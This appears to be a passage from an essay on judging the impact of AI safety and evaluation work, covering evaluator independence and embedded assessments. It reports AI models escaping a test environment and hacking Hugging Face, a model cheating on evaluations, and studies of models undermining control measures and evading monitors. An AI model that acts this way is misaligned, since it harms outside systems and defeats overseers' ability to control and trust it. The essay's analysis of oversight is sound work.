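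The original researchers accept the correction but draw a different conclusion from it. In *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas*, Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2015) report that the correction lowers the estimated fall in serious infections among children within 3 kilometers of a treated school only from 11 percentage points to 9. For children between 3 and 6 kilometers away, the estimate drops from 10 points to 5 and is no longer statistically significant. The estimate that three quarters of the benefit goes to others predates this correction, so it may be too high.

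Researchers also disagree about whether treating every child does any good. Cochrane's *Deworming school children in low- and middle-income countries*, a review of 51 trials, concludes that regular mass treatment doesn't appear to improve height, cognition, school performance or survival. It leaves open whether children attend school more often. In *Meta-analysis and public policy*, Croke, Hamory and colleagues (2024) included some trials that Cochrane had left out and used more precise estimates from others. They found an average weight gain of 0.15 kg where more than 20% of people have worms, and judged mass treatment cost-effective. Two of the co-authors, Kremer and Miguel, have a reputation to defend, but the drugs are cheap enough that even a small benefit could justify them.

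GiveWell (2025) has become more skeptical of deworming but still supports it in four Nigerian states. It is ending its support in Kenya, where the share of people with soil-transmitted worms fell from about 32% to 6%. It no longer considers deworming a high priority, partly because it isn't confident that continuing to treat children is cost-effective.

The take-up figures can't settle this dispute. If Kremer and Miguel are right, 19% of families paid for an excellent program that mostly benefited others. If Cochrane is right, the other 81% may have sensibly declined to pay for something that would have done little for anyone. Researchers needed trials comparing treated and untreated children to make any progress, and they still disagree.

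Kremer and Miguel add that a charity may never have to face such doubts, because the people it serves cannot hold it to account. AI safety organizations are in a similar position with the public, which is one reason to want an outside check on their work, even if adoption is a poor one.

### Work the developer would have done anyway

A safety organization's counterfactual effect is only the difference between what happens with its work and what would have happened without it. If the organization hadn't built the jailbreak scan, the developer might have built one itself. The model so far does not include this possibility, because its baseline for each piece of work is that nobody else would have done it.

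Suppose the scan prevents harm at a steady rate for two years, for a total benefit of 20, as in the table. If the developer would have built the same scan three months later, the organization's counterfactual effect is three months of that benefit, or 20 × 3 ÷ 24 = 2.5. Because the developer uses the organization's scan for the full two years, anyone who looked only at uptake would credit the organization with all 20, eight times its counterfactual effect.

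Some people in AI safety think this kind of displacement is common. They reason that companies already have commercial motives to work on safety, since an accident could damage their brand, get them sued or lead to new regulation. A profit-seeking company would therefore keep spending on safety until the next dollar would earn more by making models more capable. If an outsider does some of that safety work for free, the company can do less of it and may spend the savings on more capable models.

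This is a problem for organizations that rely on uptake, because developers are most eager to adopt the work they had the most reason to do themselves. In the table, the developer gains enough from the weak biology test, the rudeness test and the jailbreak scan that it might build its own versions of all three, but it would never build the sabotage audit. An organization that got the audit adopted, perhaps by persuading a legislature to require it, could therefore claim credit for nearly the full benefit of 40.

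The argument has become more important since July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Companies now have stronger commercial reasons to prevent such incidents, so they are more likely to do some of the work that safety organizations used to do for them.

There are several reasons to think displacement is incomplete. One is that a developer may release several models in the three months before its own scan is ready, and the organization's scan could protect the users of all of them. If the most dangerous jailbreak appeared during that time, the organization would deserve most of the credit for the scan's benefit, and the calculated figure of 2.5 would be far too low.

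A developer's own version may also be worse, like the easier form of SecureBio's virology test that OpenAI ran. Outsiders have more reason to trust a result that the developer didn't produce. If a safety organization publishes its test, developers that would never have built one can use it. The organization should count the full benefit of their using it, even if the test's best-known user would soon have built its own.

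The argument also assumes that companies calculate their safety spending more precisely than they probably do. If Karnofsky is right that Anthropic's frontier safety policy made its models harder to misuse, then an idea METR helped develop added to the company's safety work and didn't just replace some of it. A company's budget may also take years to settle at its most profitable level, and in AI, conditions usually change long before then.

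A safety organization can learn about displacement by asking the developer's engineers what they had planned to build before the offer. It can also look at similar companies that didn't adopt its work. If two of them built their own jailbreak scans within a few months, the organization probably made less difference than its list of users suggests. If they still had no scans after two years, it probably made more of a difference, though the companies that declined may have been the ones that cared least about jailbreaks.

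### Incidents that would have caused alarm

The same people also argue that safety work can do too little good even when nobody else would have done it. Visible accidents make companies, governments and the public more worried about AI, and they respond with more safety work and stricter rules. As accidents become rarer, the worry fades and these efforts weaken. On this view, someone who prevents a visible accident also prevents the safety efforts it would have prompted, so AI ends up no safer overall.

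The Hugging Face incident is their main example. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models hacked the systems surrounding the test, got out and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The damage was limited, and many people called the incident a "warning shot".

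Suppose in June a safety organization had given OpenAI a better way to contain its models. OpenAI might have adopted it and prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But then OpenAI might not have paused training new models for two weeks, as it did after learning of the attack, and politicians would have had one less reason to consider stronger laws. If the attack made a good law much more likely, preventing the attack could have left the world less safe.

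An incident can do more good than harm if it makes a useful law sufficiently more likely. Suppose an incident does 10 units of harm, and the law would prevent 200. If the incident makes the law 4 percentage points more likely, the expected benefit is 8 units, so the incident does more harm than good. If it makes the law 6 points more likely, the expected benefit is 12, and preventing the incident would be a mistake. Nobody can estimate the political effect of an accident to within 2 percentage points, so a safety organization can't use this argument to decide which incidents to let happen.

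People who make the argument agree that companies will need strong controls by the time models could take over the world without them. Until then, they would rather fund political advocacy, research on how to verify a treaty, or ambitious alignment research that companies have little commercial reason to do. Some would also hold back new methods of controlling AI until models become more dangerous.

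That plan depends on knowing when models will become dangerous enough. Companies would need time to install the controls and find their faults, so an organization that waited for a clear sign might be too late. It also can't count on the next accident being small. Booth notes that the same behavior in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse, and the people harmed wouldn't have agreed to suffer for the sake of better laws.

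An accident may not lead to better laws, because people can disagree about what it means. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who objects to calling the models "rogue". He thinks they did what OpenAI had asked and found a way to cheat. A politician who agreed with him might ask for more secure test environments, while one who thought the models had escaped human control might want to stop companies from training more capable ones. Governments can also overreact, or lose interest before passing any laws.

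The argument is weakest for evaluations, which can cause alarm without an accident. METR warned the public when it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at an unusually high rate. But an evaluator that tells only the developer may prevent an accident without warning anyone else. That gives evaluators another reason to insist on the right to publish, even when a developer offers to fix the problem quietly.

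### How much uptake should change a judgment

Displacement, false assurance and externalities make adoption weaker evidence that work reduces risk, but they don't make it worthless. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that a piece of work reduces risk, compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose also that a developer adopts work that reduces risk 50% of the time and work that doesn't 40% of the time. The second figure is close to the first because developers also adopt work for publicity, work they would soon have done themselves, and tests that give them false assurance. By Bayes' rule, learning that a developer has adopted the work should raise the funder's estimate from 30% to about 35%.

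If the developer adopts the work, the chance that it reduces risk is:

(0.30 × 0.50) ÷ (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 0.35

The funder should therefore become only slightly more confident, going from 30% to 35%. If the developer refuses the work, she should go down to 26%. A much rarer event, a developer delaying a release because of a finding, would tell her far more. Suppose this happens with 10% of the work that reduces risk and 1% of the work that doesn't:

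| What the funder learns | Chance if the work reduces risk | Chance if it doesn't | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer adopted the work | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| The developer didn't adopt it | 50% | 60% | 26% |
| The developer delayed a release because of it | 10% | 1% | 81% |
| The developer didn't delay a release because of it | 90% | 99% | 28% |

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pieces of work reduce risk, and that 30 of those 300 lead to a delay, compared with 7 of the other 700. Then 30 of the 37 pieces that lead to a delay, or 81%, reduce risk.

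A delay is strong evidence because a developer has few reasons to accept one unless it believes the finding. It may give up an engineer's afternoon for good publicity, but rarely a month of revenue.

The lack of a delay is only weak evidence that work didn't reduce risk, because 270 of the 300 pieces of work that reduce risk never cause one. The evaluator may have found a problem that the developer could fix before launch, or the finding may have influenced a later model. The public silence that followed most of the significant findings in the Belfer Center study is weak evidence too.

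The 81% estimate depends heavily on how often useless work causes a delay. Evaluators can raise false alarms, and a company whose model isn't ready might prefer to blame a safety finding for a delay. If work that doesn't reduce risk led to a delay 5% of the time instead of 1%, the funder's estimate would rise only to 46%. There is no clear public example of such a delay, so nobody can work out either rate from experience.

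The effect of ordinary adoption is even less certain, because it could be evidence against the work's value. Suppose that the work that reduces risk is usually demanding, like the sabotage audit, so developers adopt only 30% of it, while they adopt 50% of the rest. Adoption should then lower the funder's estimate of the chance that a piece of work reduces risk from 30% to 20%, and refusal should raise it to about 38%. Unless the funder knows whether valuable work is easier or harder to adopt than worthless work, they can't tell whether adoption should raise or lower their estimate.

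She can learn more by asking why the developer said no. Suppose its engineers complain that a test gives different results each time they run it, and she would expect this complaint for 5% of the work that reduces risk and 30% of the work that doesn't. Her estimate that the work reduces risk should fall to about 7%. Suppose instead that the developer refuses because the test requires too much access to its internal systems, and she would expect this objection for 20% of the work that reduces risk and 10% of the work that doesn't. Her estimate should then rise to 46%.

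Developers may not give their real reasons. For example, they may say that a test is unreliable because that is more polite than admitting that its results might be embarrassing. But the safety organization can check that complaint by running the test again.

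## How users' choices can favor convenient work

Developers choose which evaluators to work with, and evaluators know it. This can bias what the public learns about AI in at least three ways, even if no developer ever asks for anything improper:

- An evaluator finds that a model hides its mistakes, but writes a milder report because it wants to test the next model too.
- An evaluator reports everything it finds, but tests what the developer is curious about and never proposes the sabotage audit that the developer would refuse.
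- Two groups of evaluators are equally honest, and each uses the method it believes in. Developers invite the group whose method is less trouble, so that group hires and publishes more while the other shrinks.

The last of these is selection for convenience, in which work that places little burden on its users tends to be adopted and to grow, whatever its effect on risk. It is the hardest to prevent. A guaranteed right to publish would make it easier for an evaluator to report bad news, but it wouldn't help a group that nobody invites to do an evaluation.

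### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Softened findings are easiest to detect where someone can repeat the measurement. In Gujarat, India, factories likely to pollute heavily must send the state regulator an audit every year, and for a long time each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

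The researchers and the regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. At those plants:

- The researchers picked the auditor at random, so the plant couldn't choose or dismiss one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

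The other plants kept the old system, but the colleges secretly repeated some readings there too. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles from boilers, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit and rarely reported very low pollution, which was more likely to attract attention.

Under the old system, about 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules cut such false readings by about 80%. The plants also cut their emissions, by 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, which attributes the fall mainly to the dirtiest plants. J-PAL, the research network to which the experimenters belong, also reports that Gujarat has assigned auditors at random since 2015.

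Some audit firms worked at plants under both sets of rules at once. They reported higher pollution under the new rules, when the plant didn't hire them and somebody checked their work. So the improvement came at least partly from the same firms becoming more truthful, not only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one achieved. They suspect that none would have worked well alone. A plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors who expected checks would still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants hired them.

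The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator willing to act. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty. If the regulator had filed the audits and done nothing, more truthful reports might not have made the air cleaner.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Auditors in Gujarat were inventing numbers, but payment may also influence people who are making a difficult judgment in good faith, such as how likely a company is to repay its debts. A company that borrows by issuing bonds wants a high credit rating because investors will then accept a lower interest rate. Rating agencies used to charge investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and its competitor S&P did the same in July 1974, so for about four years issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P for ratings of the same bonds.

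In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2011), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared. The researchers estimate that this increase saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

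A change in the economy can't easily explain the rise, because it should have affected Moody's ratings too. And S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. That is what one would expect if fees were influencing its judgment.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a kinder explanation. A company that pays an agency may also give it information the public doesn't have. After the switch, agencies paid by issuers became better than those paid by investors at predicting defaults and gave earlier warning. When they were more optimistic about a company, it tended to earn higher profits later. S&P may therefore have raised some ratings because it had learned something good about the issuer.

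Both explanations could be partly right, since an agency can learn more about all its clients and still be lenient with the most profitable ones. AI evaluators have the same difficulty. METR knew about GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct inside OpenAI only because OpenAI told it, and an evaluator on worse terms with the company might not have been told.

### When access replaces the fee

A developer can't punish METR by cutting its pay, because METR takes no fee, but it can withhold its next model. Gujarat's old audit system resembles AI evaluation in some respects more than others:

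| | Gujarat before the reform | Evaluation of an unreleased AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who usually chooses the evaluator | The plant | The developer |
| What the evaluator can lose | The fee | Access to the next model |
| Who can repeat the test | Anyone with standard equipment and permission to enter | Only someone with similar access |
| Who decides what to do about a bad result | The regulator | Usually the developer |

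METR also has only a handful of developers to work with, whereas an auditor in Gujarat that lost one plant could look for work at hundreds of others. Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI evaluators too. Dozens of firms audited plants in Gujarat and all took the same kinds of readings, but an evaluator that specializes in virology can't simply swap places with one that studies deception.

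Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that evaluators who rely on a developer's models and computing feel pressure to avoid findings that might lead them to lose access, even if nobody threatens them. Among the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, those whose teams designed the tests but didn't control the computing, data, funding and model access had at most partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes whether an evaluator can probe a model aggressively without risk of losing access.

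Rules about a single evaluation can't fully remove this pressure. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1's employment check doesn't cover recent jobs or pending job offers, and that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. He imagines an evaluator whose sister works for the company he is testing. She offers him a job at four times his salary, and he worries that anything less than a glowing report would lose him the job and all future evaluations. The example is invented, so it shows a gap in the rules but not that anyone has exploited it.

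The public record is more encouraging. Less than five months after METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR. Under the terms of Apollo Research's agreement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavorable. Still, METR's finding didn't delay a launch, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would treat an evaluator as well if it cost the company a month of revenue.

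An evaluator can also make itself less dependent on developers. Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* describes the kinds of work outside assessors do. A reader compared these assessors to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that kept quiet about fraud at Enron because it depended on Enron's business. Buck agreed that the tension was worrying, but replied that his own organization, Redwood, depends little on official relationships with developers and would survive losing them.

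Assessors could also try to discourage developers from refusing access by giving a bad score to any that do. Buck points out that if assessors make their best guess about what they can't see, a company with something to hide is better off hiding it. But if they assume the worst, people may stop trusting their scores. AI Lab Watch once rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about it, and some Google DeepMind staff thought this made the ratings less credible.

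### Paying for the question

An evaluator can report every result truthfully and still leave the public unaware of the main danger if it measured something else. Adan and colleagues distinguish setting an evaluation's rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, from contributing tasks within rules that others have set. A developer that pays for a test can influence both the rules and the tasks without tampering with the results.

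FrontierMath, a mathematics test for which OpenAI commissioned 300 questions, is an older example. Epoch AI didn't disclose OpenAI's support until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model's record score on the test. Readers who had assumed that no developer was involved in FrontierMath then had reason to wonder how much the record meant.

If an OpenAI model did much worse on the 50 questions whose solutions the company can't see than on the other 250, Epoch AI would have reason to suspect that the model had learned the answers. But 50 questions can reveal only a large difference. A model that can really solve 40% of both sets would show a gap of 10 percentage points or more by chance about one time in five.

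OpenAI could benefit without cheating, though, because it had bought a hard test of an ability it was eager to advertise. A test of whether models secretly sabotage their users' work would have been much less useful for advertising, however well Epoch AI had designed it.

The money still did some good, because Epoch AI could use the test on other companies' models and the public got a better idea of how fast they were improving. But an organization that treated the commission as customer feedback could easily conclude that mathematical ability was the most important thing to measure, when OpenAI's payment was strong evidence only that OpenAI wanted to measure it.

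### Heart drugs and honest researchers

Users who favor convenient work can bias a whole field even if no researcher softens a finding or switches topics. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) use a medical disaster to explain how this happens.

Irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, set off most heart attacks, so it seemed plausible that suppressing them with drugs would save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this in 1979, warned that the drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group judged a drug by whether patients died, which takes years to find out. The researchers Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and judged a drug by whether it suppressed arrhythmias, which takes days or weeks to find out.

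Drug companies preferred to fund people who used the quick method. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs. One speaker there argued that measuring deaths would be unreasonably expensive. Morganroth had favored the quick method before he worked with the companies, so they didn't need to change his mind. Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously. The companies then canceled his contracts.

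The researchers who kept their funding published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA panels. By the mid-1980s, even researchers without industry money were using the quick method. In 1989, a randomized trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Estimates put the total deaths in the tens of thousands, and possibly the hundreds of thousands. Many of the industry-funded researchers helped lead that trial, which suggests that they had been sincere.

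Perhaps the money had influenced them without their noticing. To exclude that possibility, Holman and Bruner simulated a field in which it can't:

1. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. No treatment is truly better, with a success rate of 50% against 45% for the drug.
2. In each round, every researcher runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever option she believes is better. She then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those her colleagues share with her.
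3. Researchers measure success in different ways, so the drug may appear to work 42% of the time by one researcher's method and 51% by another's.
4. Each round there is a 2% chance that a researcher leaves. Her replacement copies the method of someone already in the field, and is more likely to copy a researcher who runs more trials.
5. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look more than 3 percentage points better than it is.

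The company changes who has influence without changing anyone's method or beliefs. Suppose one researcher leaves and 19 remain, each running 75 trials a round. If five of them use a method that makes the drug look good, the newcomer has a 26% chance of copying one of those five. If the company pays each of the five to run another 100 trials, they run 875 of the field's 1,925 trials, and the chance rises to 45%. Newcomers who copy them then qualify for the company's money too.

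In the simulations, the more funding the company provided, the less likely the researchers were to settle on the right answer. This did not happen when all the researchers used the same method, because the company then had nobody to favor.

Holman and Bruner also modeled a public agency that gave money to the most productive researchers. The agency made the bias worse, because the company's extra trials also helped its favorites qualify for public money. When the agency ignored trials that the company had paid for, the field became considerably more reliable.

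A donor who rewards adoption makes the same mistake as the agency that counted every trial. An evaluator with access to unreleased models can publish more, attract more staff and help write the field's standards. If the donor gives it more money for this, she adds to the advantage developers gave it, and groups with less convenient methods fall further behind.

The simulation shows that selection could bias a field of honest researchers, but not how often this happens, and there seems to be no study of which AI evaluators have grown and why. AI evaluation also differs from the simulation, in which the company paid only for more trials by flawed methods. An AI developer that grants access lets an evaluator see things that no other outsider can, so a donor who ignored all work that depended on access would miss some of the best evidence available.

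She could instead reserve part of her budget for methods that developers have turned down, such as the sabotage audit. Cardiologists discovered their mistake because a trial eventually counted deaths. Nobody can run a trial that counts AI catastrophes, so a faulty evaluation method could stay popular for longer, and it would be useful to have people who had never adopted it.

### The case against evaluators

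Some people who want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, think evaluators do more harm than good. They say evaluators depend on the companies they judge, put the burden of proof on the public, and draw money and talent away from campaigns for regulation. These critics also have an interest in the outcome, because they want donors to fund such campaigns instead.

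Critics who complain about evaluators' dependence on developers object partly to staff ties, since many people at evaluation organizations used to work for developers or have close friends there. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, gives the example of Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Defenders of evaluators reply that expertise is scarce and that financial regulators also hire people who know Wall Street. They would rather critics identify a decision that an evaluator got wrong than point to personal ties, such as having once shared a house.

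The critics also report that unnamed insiders have told them an evaluator would lose access if it spoke out against a company. At least one defender considers this a much better objection than the one about friends and former jobs, and the Gujarat experiment supports him. The audit firms that worked under both sets of rules had the same staff and history under each, yet they told the truth more often when the plants they audited didn't hire them.

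The critics object that evaluators let a company carry on until someone shows that its model is dangerous. They think the burden of proof should be on the company to show that its model is safe, because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and an evaluation would detect that ability 70% of the time. If the evaluator finds nothing, the chance falls to about 3%. The company could then release the model if the rule allows any model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, but not if the rule requires the company to show that the risk is below 1%.

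The evaluator does the same work in both cases, so the burden of proof depends on the rule. But evaluators can make a lenient rule seem more acceptable if people take "we found nothing" to mean "it is safe". A sympathetic reader of the critics' argument adds that someone who hears that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may become complacent, and later regret not worrying sooner.

Defenders respond that anyone who wants a law must persuade legislators that it is needed, so the public starts with the burden of proof whether or not evaluators exist. They compare AI to medicines, which Americans could once sell without proving anything. In 1962, after an outcry over a drug, Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Congress could do this partly because earlier laws had already created an agency to build on.

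The two sides disagree most about whether evaluators help or hinder regulation. Critics say evaluations are useful only if a law makes companies act on them, and no such law existed when they wrote. Defenders point to laws in the European Union, California, New York, Texas and South Korea. They also argue legislators find it easier to require something that already works. If evaluators have tested their methods with willing companies, a law only has to make the unwilling ones take part. Otherwise legislators would have to create an agency with broad powers and let it work out the tests later, which would need more political support.

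These laws rebut the claim that evaluations have no regulation to serve, but critics can still complain that a company can carry on after a bad result, since Karnofsky, who knows the laws well, thinks none of them comes close to requiring a pause.

Nobody has measured whether evaluators draw support away from campaigns. If METR closed, its donors might pay for campaigns, or for something unrelated to AI. Evaluators can also argue for regulation, as Hobbhahn did in his Senate testimony. But a developer might prefer to invite evaluators who stay out of politics, and evaluators like Hobbhahn would then become rarer even if none of them changed their minds.

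### Whether an outside finding has held back a release

The critics said that, as far as they knew, no company had ever blocked, postponed or restricted a model before release because of an outside evaluation. Readers can check this claim against the public record. It may now be out of date, because developers have since held back several models.

In the latest case, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026, that the company would delay its newest model by six weeks and limit employees' use of it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had found its classifiers for blocking misuse "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. METR and SecureBio had people working inside Anthropic by then, and they may have contributed, but Amodei did not credit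 any outsider in his explanation. OpenAI decided in September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety*.

The claim therefore still holds for postponed releases, as far as the public can tell. It is too strong for restrictions, because companies credited outsiders for changes that followed 25 of the significant findings in the Belfer Center study. Some of those changes may have come after release, but they limited what people could do with the models.

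Even a company that responds to outside testing may not wait to find out whether its response worked. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI announced that it had dealt with a problem in the model's safeguards, and that outside testers it had recruited had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute could not properly test that version. OpenAI released the model anyway. Waiting even a week for the institute to finish would have been the first clear public case of a developer delaying a frontier model for an outside evaluator.

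## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. The evaluators may see unreleased models, training records and internal documents, and then publish a report on their findings. These embedded assessments require a lot from a developer, so an invitation should be unusually good evidence that the developer values the evaluator's work.

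Unlike most customers, AI developers can decide what an evaluator may inspect and remove passages from what it publishes, so embedded assessments are the hardest test of the comparison between developers and customers. What an evaluator can learn from an invitation depends on the terms, and OpenAI's fall well short of what its chief executive promised.

### From a three-week pilot to four agreements

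METR ran a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days investigating an incident at OpenAI.

In September the heads of the companies made much bigger promises. Apollo Research recounts that they called for the industry to pace frontier AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and on September 12 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By September 18, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also called for embedding outsiders.

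Anthropic made its arrangement in October, and by late November METR and SecureBio had people working there. OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under a White House accord, but Mowshowitz points out that it didn't mention Altman's pledge.

METR staff had suggested placing an employee inside a developer well before 2026. They thought that developers' reluctance to share access limited METR more than its own capacity did. The September pledges therefore don't show that METR's work had suddenly become more useful. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman made his promise after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field and the public had begun to worry about catastrophic risks.

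Anthropic's March pilot with METR is better evidence of demand, because it came months before the attack and the pledges. OpenAI's four agreements are also weaker evidence than agreements with four separate companies would be, because one company made all four decisions, probably for much the same reasons.

### Who chose the evaluators and the questions

The developers decided which evaluators to let in, whereas Gujarat's regulator now assigns pollution auditors to companies. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must also approve the individual staff who take part, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A company would be reckless not to vet people who will see its unreleased models, but it could use the same power to keep out a stubborn investigator.

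The four evaluators have different tasks:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them, or their successors, under control.
- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It also tests how well developers' monitoring systems catch misconduct by AI agents.
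- **Transluce** will spend six weeks from early December judging how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- **Goodfire** will use its interpretability tools to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

Apollo, METR and Transluce are asking questions whose answers could embarrass OpenAI. That is an improvement on FrontierMath, where OpenAI paid for a test of an ability it was eager to advertise. METR may also choose its own priorities and experiments, but only within the one training run and the access it has agreed on with OpenAI.

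Apollo will assess four claims that OpenAI would presumably like to be true: that training didn't reward subversion, that tough tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo had recommended in September that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, so OpenAI didn't simply impose this format.

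An evaluator and a developer can agree on a question but disagree about how much the evaluator needs to see. By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about this in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI took the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the complaint a mischaracterization of the "initial access" OpenAI had meant to give. Chen was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two organizations were still talking.

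Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the access is insufficient to assess Apollo's four claims. A clean result would certainly mean much less if Apollo saw only a small part of the training. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one of ten parts of a model's training rewarded subversion, and that Apollo would notice this 80% of the time in any part it examined:

| What Apollo examines | Chance of a problem if Apollo finds nothing |
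|---|---|
| All ten parts | 5% |
| One part, chosen at random | 19% |
| One part that OpenAI already knows is harmless | 20% |

Apollo has therefore chosen to complain and stay, which Hirschman called voice. It had already said that the pilot's terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If OpenAI now widens access, Apollo will have some evidence that OpenAI wants a real answer, or at least that it wants to avoid bad publicity.

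### Money and free computing

METR takes no money from frontier developers or their employees. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a temporary workspace.

But METR does use "significant free tokens" from developers. If METR would otherwise have to buy $2 million of tokens a year, losing the free tokens would hurt its budget about as much as losing a $2 million grant.

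This dependence is at least spread across five developers that have provided access and tokens. METR also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it hasn't been able to remove. A donor could pay for the tokens, but only a model's developer can grant access to it before release.

Goodfire's arrangement looks most like an ordinary sale, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable independently.

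If the report is right, Goodfire has stronger evidence from customers that its work is useful than any of the other three, because a company wouldn't consider spending $5 billion just for publicity. Researchers who use Goodfire's findings can also tell fairly quickly whether they helped fix a training problem, so Goodfire should get fast and detailed feedback.

But Goodfire mainly learns from that feedback how useful it is to OpenAI. A tool that finds faults in training could make a model safer, more capable or both. OpenAI would have reason to want the tool in every case, but the public would care a great deal about the difference. To learn whether its tools reduce risk, Goodfire would have to track which faults its users fixed and ask what those faults would have done in a released model.

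### What employees may tell an evaluator

An evaluator inside a company can learn things from its staff that aren't in any document. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". By her reading of the terms, only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to OpenAI's employees, and none can read its internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

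Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors and from employees who are mistaken. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but they might not know whether it was alarming.

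The approval rule could matter most for problems that only a few people have noticed. Suppose ten employees know about a fault in a model's training, and each employee who is free to talk to an evaluator has a 20% chance of mentioning it. The evaluator has an 89% chance of hearing about the fault if all ten are free to talk, but only a 49% chance if three are.

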